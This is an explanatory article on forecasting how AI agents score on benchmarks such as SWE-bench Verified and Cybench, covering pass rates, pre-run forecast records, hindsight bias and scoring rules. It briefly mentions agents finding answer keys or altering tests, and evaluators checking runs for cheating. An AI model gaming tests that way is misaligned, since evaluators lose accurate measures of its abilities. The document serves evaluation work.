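# Forecasts of agent benchmark performance and why they miss

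## What is predicted about an agent benchmark, and what counts as a miss

A forecast of agent benchmark performance is a prediction of how well an AI agent will do on a set of test tasks, made before the agent attempts them. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps, issuing a command or calling a tool, reading the result, and choosing its next action. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to agents, counting the successes. Companies use these counts to choose between models, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model can now do something dangerous. A forecast lets people plan before the count is in, and comparing the two afterwards shows how well the forecaster understood the agent.

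### Tasks, scaffolds, attempts and graders

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems. Each began as an issue, a written report of a fault or a missing feature in an open-source Python project. One problem, django__django-11099, comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's username check accepted names that ended in a line break, because the pattern it used ended in a symbol that also matches just before a final line break. The small fix replaced that symbol with one that matches only at the very end of the text.

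An agent gets the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and must change the code without seeing the tests that decide the result. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed, while others pass both before and after the fix and so catch accidental damage. To succeed, the change must apply cleanly and pass every associated test, a rule that comes from the original benchmark paper, *SWE-bench* (2023).

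The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. The research institute Epoch AI describes the version it runs in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model has a command line and tools for editing files, and it takes one action at a time. After each turn, the scaffold shows the model how many tokens (fragments of words) remain in its budget. The container has no network access, so the agent cannot look up the human repair.

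*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as one model paired with one scaffold. In the paper's results, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified in one scaffold and 34.9% in another, so a forecast that names only the model leaves a wide range of scores possible.

A security task has the same parts. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, where contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a secret string called the flag. In the task MOTP, the agent receives the address of a web server and a copy of its source files. One file contains the administrator's username and password. Another contains a faulty comparison that lets a visitor skip the one-time password check. The copied files hold a dummy flag, so the agent has to attack the server to get the real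 one. It scores 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else.

The agent in *Cybench* works in rounds. In each round, the model uses its memory to write a response that contains a command, the framework executes the command in a Linux container, and the output goes into memory for the next round. The agent stops when it submits an answer or reaches the limit on rounds.

An attempt is one such run on one task, from start to grading. The grader is whatever decides whether the attempt succeeded, such as hidden tests for the Django problem, a string comparison for MOTP, or a human reviewer elsewhere. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader marks as successful, on one task or across a whole benchmark. Evaluators often make several attempts per task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from an organisation that tests leading models,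 describes six independent runs on each task, about a thousand in all, followed by checks for cheating and for exhausted token budgets. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

A pass means only that the grader accepted the agent's work. METR (2026) had maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review changes that the automated grader had accepted, and concluded that many would not be merged.

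### Three things to forecast

The narrowest forecast is whether one agent will solve one task, such as MOTP. Evaluators can derive this forecast from past results. METR, for instance, fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the time a skilled person needs for the task. People who know the subject can also judge the task directly, and so can the agent itself. The forecast helps people decide whether to give the agent a particular job or, if the job is dangerous, whether to put safeguards in place before anyone can try it.

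A developer about to test a new model, or an old model in a new scaffold, is more likely to want the overall score. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, a reported gain of 3% in such a score might justify adopting a model or investing in a line of research. An evaluator can also use a predicted score to decide whether a benchmark is worth running, since the evaluator will learn little about the agent if it solves nearly all of the tasks or nearly none.

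Forecasters, AI companies and governments also ask what the best score by any agent will be at some future date. OpenAI describes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The date matters because safeguards, rules and harder tests take time to prepare. The agent may not exist yet, so the forecaster has to predict the pace of development and how much effort people will put into scaffolds. The forecast also depends on somebody still running the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, which could leave a question about its next result there without an answer. The accuracy of these forecasts is a separate question from the accuracy of forecasts about existing agents.

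An agent's expected overall score is the average of its chances of success on the individual tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a 0.2 chance of success on three quarters of the tasks and a 0.8 chance on the rest. Its expected score is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A forecaster who predicted a 35% chance for every task would get the expected overall score right even though the forecast for each task was wrong.

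### Success as a probability

The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, with nothing changed in between. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on real business software, reports one agent's scores on three runs of the same task. The evaluators reset the software to an identical state before each run, but the scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1.

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model usually draws each token at random from a weighted list, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely token. Temperature 0 should in theory remove the randomness, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that rounding and the way servers group requests still introduce small differences. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and end up with different solutions. The environment can also vary. In a benchmark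 of customer-service and office workflows from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a second model plays the customer and words its replies differently from run to run.

We can therefore speak of an agent's success probability, the unknown chance that it solves a given task on one attempt in a given set-up. Milletarì and Kundu treat it as a fixed number for each combination of task, agent and grader. Each attempt is then like a toss of a biased coin, and the pass rate on the task estimates the success probability. For a success probability p and n attempts, the standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At p = 0.5, that is about 0.20 with six attempts and 0.11 with twenty. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task will fail twenty attempts in a row about 36% of the time, so an agent may be able to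 solve a task that it has never solved before.

On some tasks, an agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Li and colleagues ran 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks, and their counts show that two agents with nearly the same average can have very different patterns of success across tasks.

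| Model | Pass rate over all attempts | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved sometimes | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |

The overall scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by one percentage point. A forecaster who knew which tasks GPT-6 Astra could do would predict its results correctly nearly every time. But on most tasks, Kimi-K3 could either pass or fail a single attempt, and the forecaster couldn't predict which, however much they knew about the task.

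Two standard measures describe what happens over several attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and the success probability is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

With p = 0.5 and k = 3, the chance that all three attempts fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so pass@3 is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. The chance that all three succeed, pass^3, is also 0.125.

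The older measure, pass@k, comes from code generation, where tests can pick out the one good program among several. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k because a customer needs the agent to get things right every time. The two measures can differ widely. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the model Qwen3.8-Max solved 838 tasks at least once in three attempts (k = 3), but only 129 of those on all three.

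An evaluator has to compute either measure for each task and then average the results. Putting the overall pass rate into the formulas gives the wrong answer. If an agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, its overall pass rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 0.5, because retries change nothing. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical work, has a similar case in one group of tasks, where GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 equals its pass^3.

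The formulas need care when p is only an estimate. If an agent succeeds in three of six attempts at a task, there are 20 ways to pick three of those attempts, of which one contains only successes and one only failures. The usual estimators count these selections and give a pass@3 of 19/20, or 0.95, and a pass^3 of 1/20, or 0.05. The formulas with p = 0.5 gave 0.875 and 0.125. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the estimators count selections because raising an estimated pass rate to the power k overstates pass^k on average.

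### Two senses of risk

A risk estimate is the probability that a task ends in the outcome the evaluator worries about. When someone relies on the agent, for example to process a refund or update an insurance claim, that outcome is failure, and the risk on one attempt is 1 − p, where p is the probability of success. When the task itself is dangerous, such as breaking into a server, that outcome is success, and the risk is p. A 90% pass rate therefore means a risk near 10% for the refund and near 90% for the break-in.

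Repetition raises the risk of both ordinary errors and successful attacks. If a business needs an agent to process three refunds correctly, and the agent gets each one right with probability p = 0.9, the chance of at least one error is 27%, which is 1 − pass^3. An attacker who needs only one success in three tries, each with p = 0.1, also has a 27% chance, which is pass@3. The attacker's figure assumes that a failed try takes little effort and alerts nobody.

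A cautious evaluator should lean towards a low success probability for the refund agent and a high one for the hacking agent. The subject of a task does not always determine which direction is cautious. Zhang and colleagues point out that defenders can also use hacking agents to find and repair weaknesses. A defender who depends on such an agent has reason to fear its failures.

### Kinds of miss

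A forecast and a result can disagree for quite different reasons:

- Bias in one direction means that the forecasts are mostly too low or mostly too high, as when a forecaster expects an agent to solve 40% of a benchmark and it solves 60%.
- Overconfidence means that the probabilities lie too close to 0 and 1, so that the agent solves many more than one in twenty of the tasks given 5% and fails many more than one in twenty of those given 95%.
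- Poor discrimination means that solved and unsolved tasks had received much the same probabilities, even if the average was right.
- Chance means that the probability was sound and the less likely outcome happened, as it should on about three in ten of the tasks given 30%.
- A wrong or changed measurement means that the task, the grader or the set-up was faulty or differed from what the forecaster had in mind.

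If an agent solves a task that a forecaster gave it a 10% chance of solving, the forecaster may have been biased, overconfident or unlucky. One result is rarely enough to determine which. Over many tasks, scoring rules (formulas that grade probabilities against outcomes) and related checks can begin to separate these explanations.

Chance also affects overall scores. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a forecast misses a single run by two points, the difference may be due entirely to chance.

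Faults in measurement can make a forecaster look too pessimistic or too optimistic. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. Anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier results would have predicted too low a score, even if they had judged the models correctly. OpenAI audited 138 problems from the same benchmark that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The grader could fail an agent that had repaired the code in such a problem, making a forecaster who correctly expected the repair look too optimistic.

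## Writing the prediction down before the run

In a pre-run record, a forecaster writes down, before an agent starts, how likely it is to solve each task, the exact set-up, and who or what will judge the result. Without a record, an evaluator who sees a surprising score has to rely on memory to decide how surprising it was, and psychologists have found good reasons to distrust that kind of memory.

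### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, an error known as hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those whose account included an extra sentence saying the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who were told a false outcome, such as a Gurkha victory, also rated that outcome more likely than the uninformed students did.

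Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment on four stories, giving 24 such comparisons. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all of them, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, he told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more the report multiplied its estimated odds, so the bias may be worst for results that should most surprise a forecaster.

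Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after early defeats. An evaluator who reads the log of a successful attempt at MOTP, the web-server task from *Cybench*, could make the same mistake. The faulty password check is in the files the agent receives, and the task can look easy to someone who has already seen the agent exploit it.

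Memory of one's own forecasts is no more reliable. For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in 1972 to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Some time after the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates. About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months.

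Students believed that 10% of the outcomes they had originally called impossible had happened, along with 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But of the outcomes they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, they believed very few had happened. Other students, who made no forecast and later guessed what they would have answered, showed much the same bias. Making a forecast therefore gives little protection against this bias unless somebody keeps the original numbers.

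*Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in FORRT's online catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiment and two failed ones. The successful study, with 890 participants, found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* by Seda and colleagues (2025), found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect of 0.12 when all its comparisons were pooled. A related experiment from 1977 is closer to benchmark forecasting because its participants judged the results of scientific studies. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one replication, which succeeded with 608 participants and an effect of 0.40. Although the size of the bias is uncertain, a written record of the prediction protects against it.

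Some change of mind after a result is justified. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of drawing from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If the first four draws are two of each colour and the fifth is blue, the estimated chance of blue should rise above 50%. An evaluator who sees an agent solve a task should also raise the estimate for that task. The written prediction preserves the earlier estimate, so the evaluator can see how large the change is and whether the forecasting method needs repair.

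### Forecasts of experiments in social science

Economists have begun to collect predictions of research results for similar reasons. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, observe that people often respond to a new finding by claiming that it isn't surprising. If researchers collect forecasts before a study, they can compare its result with what experts expected. This is especially useful when a treatment has no effect. Journals rarely publish such results, but they are informative if most experts had predicted a large effect. An agent's failure on a task can be informative in the same way, provided forecasters recorded beforehand that they expected it to succeed.

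The same economists developed the Social Science Prediction Platform. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, researchers post a 5-to-15-minute survey that other people use to predict the study's results. By June 2026, the platform had gathered 76,313 predictions across 150 studies.

These records have exposed errors that individual forecasters could hardly have noticed. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) examined the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, although the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect. More confident forecasters were less accurate. An evaluation team that keeps its own records can look for the same patterns in its forecasts of agent performance.

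The economists' work also suggests asking several people. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope, 208 experts predicted the results of 15 treatments, and the average of their forecasts was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones. A team can get this benefit by having each member write down a forecast before seeing anyone else's, then recording the average alongside the individual forecasts.

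The record should also include the question as forecasters saw it. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) varied the format of their questions and found that most changes made little difference, but people given a slider with a wider range made higher forecasts.

### Wording that can turn out wrong

If a forecaster writes "the agent will struggle with this task" about MOTP, they can claim to have been right whether the agent fails or finds the flag after thirty rounds of wrong turns. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people do the same in wider debates about AI. They claim that AI can never reason, but avoid claims that a specific event could refute, such as that no AI system will ever beat a human at Go. He also asks for probabilities, because they distinguish a confident mistake from a guess that went wrong.

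A better version of the MOTP forecast, with invented details, would be:

> The agent has a 10% chance of submitting the correct flag on its first attempt at MOTP. The agent is model M (version of 1 October 2026) in scaffold S (version 2.3), with a Linux command line and network access only to the target server. It may use up to 2 million tokens and 60 minutes. A flag is correct if it passes the benchmark's string comparison (version 1.0).

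Writing the prediction down before the run lets two people who disagree about the agent agree on what would count as success. Forecasters call the rules for settling a question its resolution criteria, and even experienced question writers often get them wrong. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus, a large forecasting website, has had to annul about 8% of its questions.

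Bosse and colleagues built a system in which language models write questions about world events and then check them for ambiguity. An expert forecaster tried to settle 100 of these questions by hand and had to annul three because the necessary data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the sources accepted by the other two didn't publish the figure. Outside experts also read a sample of the questions and rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. They marked another 16.8% as trivial or uninteresting, although those could be settled.

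According to Bosse and colleagues, some of the hardest questions to settle are those that require showing that an obscure event did not happen. A forecast that no agent will score above 90% on a benchmark by December has this problem, because a high score could appear in a paper that few people read. The forecaster can avoid this by naming one leaderboard and a date to check it.

Clear criteria can also stop working when the thing they refer to changes. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people about AI progress over the coming year. Two questions asked whether OpenAI would rate any of its models as a "High" risk, one for persuasion and the other for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the policy that defined those ratings. The new version dropped persuasion and assessed the weapons risks differently,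 so the organisers could no longer settle either question. They had protected their question about *Cybench* from this problem by limiting it to the 40 tasks in the original August 2024 release.

### The record, step by step

A forecaster who is about to run the agent controls most of the set-up and can prevent many of these problems. The steps below are in order because the probabilities depend on the set-up and everything has to be in place before the forecast is locked.

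1. Identify the agent. The record gives the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature, then the version of the scaffold and every tool the agent can use. The model's name alone is not enough, as Devstral-2's very different scores in two scaffolds showed.

2. Set the limits. These include the tokens, time and rounds available for each attempt, since a larger budget can change the result, and the number of attempts. The record also states how several attempts become one result. Binksmith and colleagues accepted only one-attempt scores on SWE-bench Verified, so they did not count a 71.7% reported for OpenAI's o3 before its release, which came from the best of five attempts. They reasoned that an engineer repairing real code usually has no hidden tests with which to pick the best of five.

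3. Fix the tasks and the grader. The forecaster lists the tasks by name, notes the version of the grader and saves a copy of both. A result for a different set of tasks may not settle the forecast. Binksmith and colleagues asked about the best score on seven research tasks from a benchmark called RE-Bench, but the leading result they could report in May 2025 covered only five of the seven, and they had to estimate it from a graph.

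4. State the probabilities. Each task gets a probability of success on one attempt, and the total gets a range along with the forecaster's confidence in it. Carlini, for example, asks for ranges that people are 90% sure will contain the answer. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 claims that surprise is impossible, which is seldom true of an agent.

5. Give a reason for each probability. One sentence is enough, such as "the agent has solved two similar web tasks, but this one also requires it to notice a faulty comparison". If the agent then succeeds without noticing the comparison, the forecaster learns that the task had an easier route. The reasons should include the past results that the forecaster relied on, because these may be out of date. Binksmith and colleagues told their respondents that the best score on *Cybench* was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured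 45%.

6. Choose the scoring rule and a baseline. The baseline is a simple forecast that the forecaster hopes to beat, such as giving every task the previous model's overall pass rate. Someone who chooses either of these after the run can pick whichever makes the forecasts look best.

7. Decide how to treat broken tasks and cheating. A task may turn out to be impossible, or the agent may find the answer key or alter the tests. The record might exclude broken tasks from the score and count cheating as failure, while keeping the grader's original verdicts for comparison. Whatever the rule, reviewers should apply it to expected and unexpected results alike, ideally without knowing the forecasts. If they examine only the surprising successes, they will remove some false successes and leave all the false failures in place, making the agent look weaker than it is.

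8. Time-stamp and lock the record. A date typed into a file proves little, since the author can change it later. The forecaster can send a copy to someone outside the team or publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the string, and even a small edit would produce a different one. If the set-up has to change before the run, the forecaster adds a new, dated forecast and leaves the old one in place.

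### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator completes these steps for ten tasks, A to J, and then runs the agent once on each. The numbers in this example are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| Task | Forecast probability of success | Result of first attempt (1 = solved, 0 = not solved) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | 0.90 | 1 |
| C | 0.90 | 1 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 |
| E | 0.70 | 0 |
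| F | 0.60 | 1 |
| G | 0.30 | 1 |
| H | 0.20 | 0 |
| I | 0.10 | 1 |
| J | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 7 |

The forecast total is the sum of the ten probabilities. If the task outcomes are independent, the agent should solve between 4 and 7 tasks about 92% of the time. The result of 7 is at the upper edge of this range. In practice, one problem, such as a failing tool, may affect all the tasks, and the range should then be wider.

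Four tasks, G to J, had a forecast chance of success below 50%, so they count as predicted failures. The agent solved two of them, G and I, which are its unexpected successes. It failed on E, which had a 70% forecast chance of success.

Without the table, the evaluator might later remember G as an even bet. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. That forecaster may resolve to prepare better for events that seem 50% likely, and will be unprepared again when the next 30% event happens.

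## How to score the predictions

After the agent has attempted tasks A to J, the evaluator can score each forecast using the rule named in the pre-run record. The evaluator can then average the ten scores and compare the result with the average for another forecaster or a simple baseline.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Let x be the stated probability of success, and let y be 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it did not. The two most common rules are

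Brier score = (x − y)²

logarithmic score = −ln x if y = 1, and −ln(1 − x) if y = 0,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lower is better for both, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, applied it to ten forecasts of rain made at the US Weather Bureau. He added the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so his scores range from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, which most people would now report as 0.095. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the logarithmic score back at least to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

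| Task | Forecast | Result | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.105 |
| C | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0100 | 0.105 |
| D | 0.80 | 1 | 0.0400 | 0.223 |
| E | 0.70 | 0 | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
| F | 0.60 | 1 | 0.1600 | 0.511 |
| G | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 | 1.204 |
| H | 0.20 | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.223 |
| I | 0.10 | 1 | 0.8100 | 2.303 |
| J | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.051 |
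| Average | | | 0.2055 | 0.598 |

Task I alone supplies 39% of the Brier total and 38% of the logarithmic total. If its grader wrongly accepted the agent's work, a large part of the forecaster's average score would come from the grading error rather than from poor forecasting.

The logarithmic total can also be converted to a probability. If the results are independent, the forecaster gave this exact pattern of seven successes and three failures a probability of e^(−5.98), or about 1 in 396. That is about 2.6 times the probability of 1 in 1,024 given by someone who assigned every task a 50% chance.

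### Why honesty is the best strategy

Forecasters call a rule proper if nobody can expect to improve their score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper if every other probability has a worse expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of success is p but states x. For the Brier score, the expected result is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

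The last term does not depend on x, and the squared term is zero only when x = p. For the logarithmic score, the expected result is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and its slope as x changes is

(x − p) / (x(1 − x)).

The slope is negative below p and positive above it, so the lowest point is again at x = p.

Some natural-looking rules fail this test, such as scoring each forecast by the plain distance between x and y. A forecaster who believes that task E has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming certainty. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate. Brier wrote that under his own rule, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

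Counting the forecasts that fell on the wrong side of 50% is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one, because it scores forecasts of 51% and 99% the same. The forecaster in the example has three such errors, on E, G and I. Someone who predicted success on every task would also have three, on E, H and J, without knowing how the tasks differ.

### Which of the two to use

The two rules differ most on confident errors. If the forecaster had given task I a 1% chance instead of 10%, the average Brier score would have risen from 0.2055 to 0.2225, still better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The average logarithmic score would have risen from 0.598 to 0.828, worse than the 0.693 for always saying 50%. If the forecaster had given the task a 0% chance, its Brier score would have been 1, the maximum, while its logarithmic score would have been infinite, making the average infinite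 however good the other nine forecasts were.

*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four sets of day-ahead forecasts of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its logarithmic score was infinite, while Dublin's was 0.587. The paper quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who rejected the logarithmic score because it makes wrongly calling something impossible "an unforgivable sin".

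Whether that severity is a fault depends on how people will use the forecasts. Suppose a safety team adds a safeguard whenever the forecast probability that an agent can carry out an attack exceeds some threshold. If missing a real attack would be 99 times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the threshold should be 1%. As Dimitriadis and colleagues explain, any proper score is a weighted average of the losses from such decisions over all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t in proportion to 1/(t(1 − t)), which is large near 0 and 1.

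The logarithmic score therefore suits dangerous tasks, where a team may act differently on a 1% chance than on a 0.1% chance. If the agent succeeds, those forecasts have nearly equal Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998) but different logarithmic scores (4.6 and 6.9). For ordinary tasks on a small benchmark, the Brier score is the safer main measure because one careless forecast of 0% cannot decide the whole comparison. Before the run, an evaluator who uses the logarithmic score should set the lowest and highest probabilities that forecasters may state.

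The logarithmic and Brier scoring rules are both in current use. Every score on the forecasting site Metaculus is a type of logarithmic score, according to Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*. Epoch AI reports results on the Brier scale for BTF-3, a test of how well AI agents forecast real events whose outcomes are already known.

### Skill and the choice of baseline

The forecaster's Brier score of 0.2055 means little without a comparison. Predicting a 50% chance of success for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25. Predicting 70%, the agent's actual pass rate, for every task gives a Brier score of 0.21 and a logarithmic score of 0.611. The forecaster did only slightly better than the 70% prediction on both measures.

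A skill score expresses such a comparison as the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removed:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score).

A skill of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they did only as well as the baseline, and a negative number means they did worse. The example's Brier skill is 0.18 against the constant 50% forecast and 0.02 against the constant 70% forecast.

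Neither baseline is quite fair. Beating 50% is often easy because few people would expect exactly half of any benchmark to be solved, and nobody could have known the 70% before the run. Brier had the same problem with rain, which fell on three of his ten occasions. A forecaster who knew this in advance and always said 30% would have scored 0.42 on his scale. Brier's alternative was to use the rate from past climate records, and an assumed rate of 20% gave 0.44.

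For an agent, the previous model's pass rate on the same benchmark serves as the climate record. If that rate was 60%, a constant forecast of 60% scores 0.22 and the forecaster's skill is 0.07. If it was 40%, the constant forecast scores 0.30 and the skill is 0.32. In the second case, much of the apparent skill comes from expecting the new model to be better than the old one, which may have required no knowledge of the individual tasks. A baseline that is harder to beat uses the previous model's pass rate on each task as the forecast for that task. An evaluator can report skill against both baselines, provided the record lists them in advance.

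Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper. On a single task with a baseline forecast of 20%, the baseline's Brier score is 0.64 if the agent succeeds and 0.04 if it fails. The skill score divides by the baseline's score, so it penalizes an error sixteen times as heavily when the agent fails as it does an equally large error when the agent succeeds. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 50% therefore does best by stating about 6%. Murphy (1973) showed that the gain from such misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. On a small benchmark, an evaluator can avoid the problem by subtracting the two scores instead of dividing them, because the forecaster cannot influence the baseline's score.

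### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score even though one is overconfident and the other discriminates poorly. Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the agent succeeds.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, found a way to measure calibration and discrimination separately. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability. For group j, let n_j be the number of tasks, x_j the stated probability and f_j the share that the agent solved. With n tasks in all and an overall pass rate r, the average Brier score equals reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

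reliability = the sum over groups of n_j(f_j − x_j)² / n

resolution = the sum over groups of n_j(f_j − r)² / n

uncertainty = r(1 − r).

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures discrimination, and it is high when the agent solved nearly all the tasks in some groups and few in others. Uncertainty, which is 0.21 in the example, depends only on the results and equals the score from forecasting r for every task.

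The reliability diagram shows the first term by plotting f_j against x_j. The points for a calibrated forecaster should lie near the diagonal. In Brier's series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only about half the time when the forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more, so the corresponding point would lie far below the diagonal.

Forecasters rarely state exactly the same probability for many tasks, so evaluators usually group nearby values into bins, such as 0 to 20%. The choice of bins can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, blame such choices for diagrams that other researchers cannot reproduce. In its 2020 preprint, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, they plotted the same 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three diagrams looked drastically different.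 An analyst who tries several sets of bins can pick the one that makes the forecasts look best.

Their remedy assumes only that tasks with higher forecasts should not have lower chances of success, and lets the results determine the bins. Applied to the running example, it works as follows:

1. Arrange the tasks from the lowest forecast to the highest: J, I, H, G, F, E, D, then B and C together, then A.
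2. Look for neighbours where the lower forecast has the higher share of successes. The agent solved I but not H, so these two form a group with a success rate of one half. It solved F but not E, so these also form a group with a rate of one half.
3. Repeat until the rates never fall. The agent solved G, whose forecast is below those of F and E, so G joins them and the group's rate becomes two thirds.

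The final rates are 0 for J, one half for I and H, two thirds for G, F and E, and 1 for the other four. These rates form the reliability curve when plotted against the original forecasts. The curve lies well above the diagonal between 10% and 30%, which suggests the forecaster was too pessimistic in that range.

If the forecaster had stated these rates instead, the average Brier score would have been 0.1167. The actual score was 0.2055, and the difference of 0.0888 measures miscalibration. Discrimination is measured against a constant forecast of 70%, which would have scored 0.21, or 0.0933 worse than 0.1167. For comparison, the table below includes Murphy's formulas with two bins, split at 50%, and with five bins, each 20 points wide. A forecast on a boundary belongs to the higher bin.

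| Method | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Uncertainty | First minus second plus third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 0.046 | 0.027 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| Five bins | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.210 | 0.208 |
| Bins set by the results | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.210 | 0.206 |

Changing from two bins to five more than doubles the forecaster's apparent discrimination. Only the last row adds up to the actual score of 0.2055, because the other two are calculated as if all forecasts in a bin were equal. But even the last row is based on only ten results, and because the procedure fits its rates to those results, it will find some miscalibration and discrimination in pure noise. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore add a band around the diagonal. They simulate many sets of results, assuming the forecasts are right, and the band covers 90% of the resulting curves.

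The rain forecasts in Niamey show why it is useful to separate miscalibration from discrimination. The world-leading European system scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for a constant forecast at the observed frequency of rain. Its miscalibration was 0.066 and its discrimination 0.044. Statistically correcting the forecasts reduced miscalibration to 0.018. Discrimination also fell, to 0.030, but the overall score improved to 0.232. The original system had useful information about which days would be wet, but its probabilities were badly scaled. An evaluator who finds this pattern in forecasts of agent performance should correct their scale before dismissing them.

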